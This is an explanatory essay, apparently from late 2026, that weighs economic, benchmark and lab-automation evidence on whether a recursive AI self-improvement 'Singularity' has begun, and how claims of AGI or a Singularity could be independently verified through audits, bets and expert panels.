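| Productivity outside information technology | rising fast, if statistics miss computing's benefits | no broad rise |

The last test addresses an objection from Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, who argued that official figures miss much of what Silicon Valley produces. If computers were improving faster than statisticians realised, the industries that use them should appear to produce more and more from the same measured inputs. Through 2014, that wasn't happening broadly.

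Only the two rising shares supported the Singularity. Nordhaus extended both trends to 80%, the level of capital's share at which growth in his simulation passed 20% a year. Capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take twenty years, but information capital's share would not reach it within a century. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* counts the other four predictions as having the wrong sign, which is slightly too strict for one of them, an elasticity that the data can't distinguish from 1.

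Nordhaus also had evidence on Quiggin's question about how strongly buyers respond when computing gets cheaper. Across 89 categories of American consumer spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to shrink slightly as a share of budgets, which slowed growth by about 0.1% a year. Six categories of information technology together gained share, but he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand among them. Either way, demand alone couldn't produce unbounded growth in his model.

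The dates are the weakest part of his work. He called the projections "primitive", and they extend straight lines even though his model predicts curves that bend upwards. The data also predate modern language models. A negative result can't rule out a runaway that has begun inside AI laboratories but hasn't yet reached the wider economy.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports his verdict. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year. Even in the extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists, growth is just over 9% a year, less than half of Nordhaus's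 threshold.

The supply of computing is changing much faster. The world's stock of AI chips, measured by computing power, has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. This should raise information capital's share of all capital, but by less than the doubling suggests, because Nordhaus measured that share by monetary value, and computing keeps getting cheaper.

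### When does improvement feed on itself?

Good's runaway requires each gain in AI's ability to do research to produce another gain at least as large, a condition Yudkowsky compared to a chain reaction. The table shows what happens after a first gain of 10 points on some scale if each later gain is 0.7 or 1.2 times the one before.

| Round | Gain at 0.7 | Total | Gain at 1.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
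| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7 | 17 | 12 | 22 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 21.9 | 14.4 | 36.4 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 27.7 | 20.7 | 74.4 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 32.4 | 51.6 | 259.6 |

At 0.7, the total never passes 33.4, while at 1.2 it has already reached almost eight times that after ten rounds.

Real companies also add chips and staff in every round. Suppose the multiplier is 0.7 and these additions are worth 3 points a round. A gain of 10 then leads to another gain of 7 + 3 = 10, and progress continues at the same pace for as long as the additions do. To an outsider, this looks the same as a multiplier of 1 with no additions. The difference shows only when the company stops adding chips and staff.

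Cunningham and his eight co-authors avoid the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in their technical work. They ask instead whether there is a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs. Two of them explain in a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, that people use "recursive self-improvement" in different ways. Some use it for any feedback at all, which already exists, others only for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for fully autonomous development.

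The condition in their paper is that three numbers multiplied together must exceed 1:

1. how much better algorithms get when research effort increases;
2. how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms get better.

Capability here means a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. Cunningham and colleagues put the first number at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year. They estimate the third at about 4.5 index points per doubling of algorithmic efficiency. The loop therefore closes only if a 4.5-point gain roughly doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

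The economists have almost no direct evidence on the second number, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. More recently, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is 9% per point, which is below the threshold. In the example above, it corresponds to a multiplier just under 0.6. The economists think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would be only about 4% per point.

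The conclusion is still fragile. Published estimates of algorithmic progress go as high as a factor of ten a year, and using ten instead of three lowers the threshold to about 7%, below Anthropic's 9%. The 9% is also an average. If one of the two doublings in engineers' productivity came in the last four points, the recent rate would be 19%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If this means total research effort is growing faster than the economists assumed, each unit of effort produces less progress and the threshold rises.

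Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that they seem to be getting stronger and an acceleration could begin in the near future. That seems a fair reading of such thin data. On the best available estimate, Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started" is therefore not true in Good's sense, though nobody can rule it out with much confidence.

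### Could an acceleration start and then stop?

A multiplier above 1 may not stay there. Suppose training an AI system involves two processes that each use half the computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing, the total would only halve. An observer might see dramatic acceleration for a year, then none until AI learned to improve the other process too. Cunningham and his co-authors call this a "growth spurt". Some algorithms also have limited room for improvement. If code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient.

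The computing needed for experiments may be another limit. The economists cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 on final training runs and the rest on experiments and other work. If better ideas need proportionally more experiments, a laboratory of brilliant AI researchers could spend most of its time waiting for chips.

A runaway might also be narrow. AI could become superhuman at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as speeding up code or proving theorems, while improving slowly at running a business or treating patients. The research loop needs only skill at the checkable tasks. The economists consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. If the acceleration is narrow, Nordhaus's tests could stay negative for years after Good's runaway has begun. The Riemann proof fits this pattern, since Lean could check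 every step.

### What does it mean that Claude "leads" 26% of the work?

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most detailed public record of how much AI research a company has handed over to AI. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI does everything. At AL3, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, where AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that over 90% was at AL3 or above.

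None of the work was rated AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, that level would require AI to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic had its own models make the ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the company also plans to give evaluators from outside organisations access comparable to its employees'.

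The index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. If Claude did that 26% instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic already faces this limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

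Anthropic found that its own pace of progress has not undergone a sustained doubling. This is the more relevant result for Good's runaway, and it is compatible with the 26%. It does not rule out a smaller acceleration, such as a 50% increase in pace.

Outsiders have good reason to want better evidence than Anthropic's word. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February risk report and judged that the evidence didn't adequately support the section's conclusion. The reviewers gave little weight to a staff survey because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. They also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of it.

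The company's figures on code are even harder to interpret. It says Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to its products and systems. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said this shows that the technology is helpful, not that it is "a great leap". He seems right about lines of code, which are easy to produce and are weak evidence of whether the next model will be better.

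Spending may be more informative. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents cost about $50 a day in April, $150 in June and $600 by late August. Over 250 working days, $600 a day comes to $150,000, comparable to a salary. Companies usually pay that much only for things they consider useful. In the economists' model, AI's share of a well-run laboratory's costs also indicates how much research depends on AI.

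To estimate the multiplier properly, they would like companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, how fast their algorithms are improving, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be subjective, but a survey is cheap and would help show which input is in short supply.

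### Why isn't a steady exponential enough?

The best-known measure of AI's progress is METR's time horizon. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. A correction in March 2026 lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but about every three months since 2024.

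A fall in the doubling time is the right kind of evidence for a runaway, because the doubling time is constant in purely exponential growth. But the fall would have to continue, and it hasn't, since later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Epoch's index similarly grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, but has since risen at a roughly steady 14 to 16 points a year, reaching 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That looks more like a single increase in pace than a runaway, in which the pace would keep rising.

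A simpler explanation for the steady rise in Epoch's index is growth in computing and algorithmic efficiency, which could account for all of it. Computing used for training has grown four- or fivefold a year, which adds 9 to 10.5 points a year at the economists' rate of 4.5 points per doubling. Algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year, which adds another 7. The total of 16 to 17.5 points is slightly more than the index has gained per year. This calculation is rough, and AI may have helped to produce some of the better algorithms.

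A steady exponential can also produce very impressive forecasts. Twenty-two researchers published a paper on 28 September 2026 about the possibility of an intelligence explosion. According to the Brazilian magazine *Exame*, its tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If METR's horizon was 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every four months, it would reach about 1,700 hours in June 2028, or ten months of full-time work. This calculation assumes no acceleration. Automating such projects could still cause acceleration, depending on the multiplier.

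Exponential growth can also end without much warning. According to The Decoder, Anthropic considered in June whether its trends were S-curves and thought it unlikely because nothing was flattening yet. The lack of flattening is some evidence against an S-curve, but an S-curve looks like an exponential for much of its first half.

METR's tasks are also now too easy to measure the best models precisely. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as "at least" 16 hours, at the upper end of what METR could measure without new tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, testers need enough tasks that it fails. If it succeeds at nearly all the longest ones, that length is beyond the test's range, and small differences in method can change the estimate a great deal. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable.

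Longer tasks are expensive to create because a 160-hour task takes a skilled person four weeks, and testers need several people to attempt it before they know how long it usually takes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that evaluators across the field are also struggling to keep their methods up to date with AI. This makes an acceleration harder to detect, because it would appear first in the most capable models, which METR can no longer place on its curve.

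### Which measures would give warning?

Anil Seth told Live Science that people will be able to identify the Singularity only in hindsight. His argument about exponential curves applies more to impressions than to measurements, because people can measure the doubling time at several dates and see whether it is shrinking.

He is probably right about the economy. A year or two of high growth could be an ordinary boom, and official statistics are published late and then revised. Capital's share of income can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as Nordhaus acknowledged. Economists could use these measures to date a Singularity afterwards, but people would have noticed 20% growth long before the final figures came out. A Singularity in Vinge's sense could also be identified only in hindsight, because nobody can score a forecast until its date has passed.

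Epoch's index could show an acceleration sooner. If AI progress doubled from 15 points a year to 30, the index would be 7.5 points above its old trend after six months, about half the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Such a gap would be hard to miss, but it wouldn't show whether AI or a large delivery of chips was responsible. The index also depends on models that outsiders can test, and Anthropic at first withheld Mythos from the public. An acceleration inside a company could therefore go on for months before it appeared in Epoch's data.

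Only measurements of the research process could give warning before progress speeds up. A rise in the multiplier from 0.6 to 0.8 and then 0.9 would be a reason to prepare, even if AI was still improving at its usual pace. The first work at AL5 would be another, because it would mean that people were no longer necessary for at least some of the loop. Seth's point applies least to these measures, but they are also the least certain, and they depend on data that companies choose to release.

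The measurements would also have to be published often enough to catch the change while it is happening. Vinge expected the triggering event to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and his fastest scenario lasted only a few hundred hours, too short for quarterly reports to catch. A slower takeoff would leave more time, but the share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, so an annual report could have missed the whole change until it was over.

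## Does a claimed Singularity need official or independent recognition?

Most of the data that could reveal an intelligence explosion early belong to the companies where it would happen. Those companies also choose how they define "AGI" and "Singularity", and they are worth more if investors believe their claims. Critics therefore argue that a developer's word shouldn't be enough to establish that a Singularity has happened. By comparison, a drug company can't define "cured" itself, keep its trial data private and then declare that its new pill works, even if it is right.

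Marcus complained in July that the executives had not defined their term, and the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) makes the same complaint about AGI. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". Neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold of evidence, and the society points out that researchers have no generally accepted test. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the meaning of “AGI” has slipped since only technical papers used the term.

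Other critics care more about who holds the evidence. The Greek technology magazine InfoCom (2026) reports on a paper by the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who signed in a personal capacity. They don't want governments to rely on the developers' word, so they call for auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reports on how much AI research the companies have automated, how fast it is progressing and how they divide their research spending. Cunningham and colleagues asked for much the same figures.

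Auditing a company is very different from announcing that the Singularity has begun, and no public body appears to be responsible for making that announcement. The closest legal equivalent is the classification of individual models. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk, and the law presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ operations. The classification imposes duties on the developer, but it is not a test of whether machines have overtaken people.

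### Verified, but still listed as open

Independent checkers confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation that offers a million dollars for a proof, still lists the problem as open, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). The institute's rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. It awarded its prize for the Poincaré conjecture in 2010, seven years after Grigori Perelman finished posting his proof. The institute might recognize the Riemann proof around 2029, but whether the proof is correct doesn't depend on that recognition.

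So people can reasonably believe a claim without official recognition, provided somebody independent has checked it. How much a check can establish depends on the subject. In the same fortnight, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI posted a theory of quantum gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists are still arguing about it, because no program can check a theory of nature the way Lean checks a proof.

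Even in mathematics, checking a proof in Lean doesn't establish that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the conjecture. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a Lean-verified proof that two classes of algebraic problem, VP and VNP, are different. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis in advance, but for VP and VNP, Anthropic admitted in its paper that the match between the formal statement and the conjecture "was judged only by AI readers", as VentureBeat reports.

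Checking the facts would settle much less for a claimed Singularity. An auditor could confirm every figure in Anthropic's automation index, and people would still disagree about whether those figures amount to a Singularity. Agreeing on a test may not be enough either. *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that two South African experts accepted the same test for Altman's July claim but reached different verdicts.

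### OpenAI's expert panel

For six months, OpenAI and Microsoft had an arrangement for verifying AGI, and a great deal of money depended on it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces its origins to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once AGI arrived, so the companies needed a way to tell when that happened. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which gives a court very little basis for deciding whether AGI has arrived.

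A later agreement reportedly defined AGI by profit instead, as the point when OpenAI had systems able to earn the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. That test is easier to apply than the charter's definition, but profit is the wrong measure because a company can earn that much without AGI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in 2024 alone, mostly from advertising.

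Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, as Fortune (2025) reports. The article reposted as *OpenAI has an AGI problem* explains that OpenAI could regain control of its technology by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft had a strong incentive to delay the declaration. OpenAI (2025) then announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI. It would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

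The arrangement's one strength was that the two parties wanted opposite verdicts, so each would have objected to a panel that favoured the other. But the panel could act only after OpenAI declared AGI, so it could not rule on an AGI that OpenAI did not declare. The companies didn't announce the panel's members or how they would choose them, and the contract's definition of AGI was not public.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer that the AGI clause is gone. The inference seems sound, because none of the terms in the April announcement depends on AGI. Even with excellent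 lawyers and complete access to the models, the two companies had decided that fixed dates were easier to work with than a test for AGI. When Brockman said in September that AGI was here, no panel was in place to check his claim.

### Bets with written terms

People who bet on AI have had to solve the same problem for much smaller sums, and some have been more careful. Long Bets, a foundation that hosts wagers on distant events, keeps the terms of each wager public, as Wired reported when the foundation was new. This makes it hard for either side to reinterpret the terms later.

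Its inaugural wager, from 2002, is Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The rules, which Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out in full, work like this:

1. Kurzweil appoints one member of a committee, Kapor appoints another, and those two choose a third.
2. The committee picks three judges, and three people whom the judges don't know.
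3. Each judge chats by text with the computer and with the three people, for two hours each, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
4. The computer must convince at least two of the judges that it is human.
5. Each judge also ranks the four from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat the median rank of at least two of the people.

The ranking protects Kapor against generous judges. If all three judges find all four candidates convincing but each ranks the computer as the least human, the computer fails even though it fooled every judge.

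These terms seem to have restrained Kurzweil himself. In 2014 the organisers of a contest claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Kurzweil stood to gain from such a claim, but he posted a transcript of his own conversation with the chatbot, found the chatbot lacking, and predicted a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

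Written terms also become outdated. The rules of Kurzweil and Kapor's bet define a human as someone whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, not even an external computer. Read strictly, that excludes almost anyone with a phone in 2026. The two can agree to change a rule if it proves infeasible, as this one surely has. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, on a question opened by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*.

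Marcus's bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage leaves more to its judges. Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by that date. Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice if he loses, and Marcus gives $2,000 if Brundage wins, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. In January 2025, users answering the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

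Some of the ten tasks are much easier to judge than others. Converting published proofs into a form that a computer can check requires 20 successes out of 20 papers, a standard Marcus and Brundage settled on after a mathematician objected to their first version. "Oscar-caliber" screenplays have no such measure, so a panel that both men accept will have months and broad discretion to decide. Marcus's count of two tasks completed is therefore only the opinion of one party to the bet.

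A bet can test a person's claim only if that person accepts it. In 2022 Marcus offered Musk a wager on AGI with five written criteria, and other people's contributions raised the pool to $500,000. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report hearing "not a word from Musk", who has since announced superintelligence without naming any criterion.

The best-drafted terms are in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person will rise at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. The deciding figure will come from the national accounts that the US Bureau of Economic Analysis already publishes, and a neutral arbiter will settle any dispute.

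The five bettors anticipated several ways the number could mislead. They measure growth from the previous peak, because an economy that falls from 100 to 80 and recovers to 100 has grown by 25% without getting richer than it was before the fall. They count only human beings in the population, in case statisticians one day include AI systems. The bureau's officials are about as independent as assessors can be, because they need no opinion about AI and could decide the bet without knowing about it.

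The bet's terms are precise, but they cover only one possible consequence of a Singularity. Moll and Ho would win even if an intelligence explosion occurred but stayed inside the laboratories until 2034. The Metaculus question on the first general AI system has a similar weakness, because its robotics test would exclude an AI that could run a research institute but had no robot hands.

### Asking a panel instead

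*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) avoids some of this rigidity by counting AGI as having arrived when more than half the members of a panel agree that it exists. The members apply the institute's written standard, which requires a system to outperform 90% of professionals on at least 90% of an occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

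The institute's median date of 2050 is therefore a forecast of when a group of experts will agree that a system has met the definition. If a system met it in 2040 and the sceptics on the panel took three years to accept this, the correct forecast would be 2043. Panels can also be inconsistent about their own definitions. A footnote in the same publication describes the threshold as beating "top human performance" on most non-physical work, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

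### Two scores for one model

ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the benchmark ARC-AGI-3, shows how an independent assessor can measure a system and still decline to give it the title its developer wants. The benchmark puts an AI in unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games. An AI's score depends partly on its harness, the software around the model that determines, among other things, what it remembers between moves.

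ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model writes. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness, 34 points more than its best result on the standard one.

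OpenAI had been arguing about this since July, when it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) to dispute an earlier model's low scores. It has a point, since people who play the games remember their own reasoning, and a model that loses its reasoning after each move is at a disadvantage. ARC Prize thinks that a future AGI should manage with the standard harness, and that different companies' models can be compared only on a shared one. Both scores are legitimate, one for the model and the other for the model with its maker's own memory system.

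The trouble began when people compared scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that the 99.9% had spread widely alongside a score of 7.8% for OpenAI's previous model, which came from the standard harness. The site admitted that it had published the same comparison. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

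OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that Astra was ["effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark"]. His claim is limited to the benchmark, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said when it released the benchmark that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, so nobody could fairly accuse it of changing its standard when Astra came close to one. It wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It is now considering how to test recursive self-improvement, which would bear more directly on the Singularity.

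Astra's launch also showed why a developer's own page is a poor record. According to The Next Web, a *Fortune* reporter compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Astra's listed rate of invented answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, and someone at another AI company said that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. That may fully explain the changes, but readers would still have got different impressions of Astra's honesty depending on what time of day they read the page.

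### Recessions and the Anthropocene

Economists and geologists have more practice at deciding whether something large has happened. US recessions, for example, are dated by a committee of academic economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private nonprofit. Government agencies use the committee's dates because they trust them, not because the law requires it. So even the best-known example of "official" recognition is independent verification by a body with a long reputation.

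The committee defines a recession as a significant decline in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. It uses judgement in applying this definition, and counted the collapse of early 2020 as a recession because it was so deep, although it lasted only two months. The committee also waits for reliable data, so it did not announce until 1 December 2008 that a recession had begun in December 2007. By then the recession had been under way for a year, Lehman Brothers had failed, and Congress had passed a $700 billion rescue of the banks without waiting for the committee's announcement.

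Geologists faced a question more like that of the Singularity when they considered whether people have changed the planet enough to start a new epoch. Supporters of an Anthropocene epoch wanted to date it from 1952, using plutonium that hydrogen-bomb tests left in the mud of a Canadian lake. In March 2024 the responsible subcommission rejected the proposal 12 to 4. Some supporters disputed the procedure, but the International Union of Geological Sciences upheld the result.

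Few of the opponents doubted that people had transformed the Earth, but many thought that farming had begun to do so thousands of years before 1952 and that seven decades are too short for an epoch. The vote did not change what people had done to the Earth, and the union expects them to go on using the word "Anthropocene" informally. A committee on the Singularity could easily reach a similar result, agreeing that AI had transformed research but rejecting the proposed date, and most newspapers would report that it had found no Singularity.

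Economists can compare a new recession with dozens of earlier ones, and geologists can compare a new boundary with many earlier ones. A Singularity committee would have no earlier Singularity for comparison, so it would not know what the early data from one look like.

### Could the judges keep up?

If Vinge was right that the decisive event may surprise even its makers, criteria written in advance might describe the wrong event, and a panel with some discretion would do better than a fixed test. But that possibility weakens the developers' authority at least as much as it weakens a fixed test, because researchers who may not notice when they cause a Singularity can't expect others to take their word that one has happened.

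Access is a harder problem, because most of the people best qualified to judge an AI company work for one, take its money or need its permission to see unreleased models. A panel that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason not to offend it, but without that goodwill the panel may see only what the public sees. Official bodies can be biased too, since a government that believes it is racing a rival has reasons to proclaim or deny a breakthrough. Letting each side appoint a member, as Kurzweil and Kapor did, helps when there are two sides. Publishing the criteria, the data and any dissent helps more, because outsiders can then repeat the judgement.

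AI could advance too quickly for any of these arrangements to work. The recession committee has taken between 4 and 21 months to announce a turning point. METR's time horizon for AI has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, a committee that took a year to decide would be describing systems with one-eighth the time horizon of the newest ones. The gap would be wider in an intelligence explosion.

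This is a good reason not to delay urgent decisions until people agree that the word "Singularity" applies. According to InfoCom, Hinton and his co-authors want limits on how fast capabilities grow and the power to stop high-stakes experiments. Officials could tie both to measurements of research and leave historians to debate later what to call the result, as economists do with recessions.

If machines far surpassed human intelligence, human judges might have to ask other machines for help, and an AI that the claimant built is not an independent assessor. In mathematics, the part of Lean that checks proofs is small enough for people to understand, although Alpöge's proof is not. A simple, trusted checker like this can verify the work of a far more capable system wherever somebody can state the question exactly, but nobody can yet do that for the question of whether the Singularity has begun.

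### Altman's claim and five questions

The bets, panels and votes suggest five questions to ask anyone who announces a Singularity. These questions only summarize the arguments above, and no research group or standards body has adopted them. The table applies them to Altman's July 2026 statement that we are now "in the singularity" and, for comparison, to MacAskill's side of the growth bet.

| Question | Altman | MacAskill's side |
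|---|---|---|
| Does the claim define the event? | no | yes, 15% growth above the previous peak |
| Did anyone fix a criterion beforehand? | no | yes |
| Can outsiders see the evidence? | partly | yes, in public statistics |
| Does someone independent assess it? | no | yes, a statistics agency |
| Could a possible result refute it? | no | yes, no such growth by the end of 2033 |

Altman's June 2025 essay comes closest to setting a criterion in advance. He expected systems that could work out novel insights in 2026 and useful robots in 2027. The mathematical results of 2026 are good evidence that he was right about the insights. But he never said that they would mark the Singularity, and in the same essay he said the takeoff had already started.

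Outsiders can see some of the evidence by testing the models OpenAI releases and reading the proofs it publishes, but not how much faster OpenAI's own research is going, which matters more for an intelligence explosion. Nobody had the job of judging the claim either. The panel in the Microsoft agreement would have dealt only with AGI, and the companies had apparently abolished it three months earlier.

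Altman's statement can be tested only if someone defines "Singularity." It is false in Kurzweil's sense and probably false in Good's. In Vinge's sense, it depends on whether technology has become harder to forecast, which nobody has measured.

A claim that fails these questions can still be correct but badly supported. Passing them doesn't make a claim important, and the growth bet does well partly because it leaves out everything that national accounts don't measure. Altman could keep his view and still make a claim that passes, such as a prediction that OpenAI's algorithms will improve twice as fast during 2027 as they did in 2025, with no more staff or chips than the company had in 2025. He would have to let an outside group examine the records, and agree in advance to accept that he was wrong if the group found otherwise.
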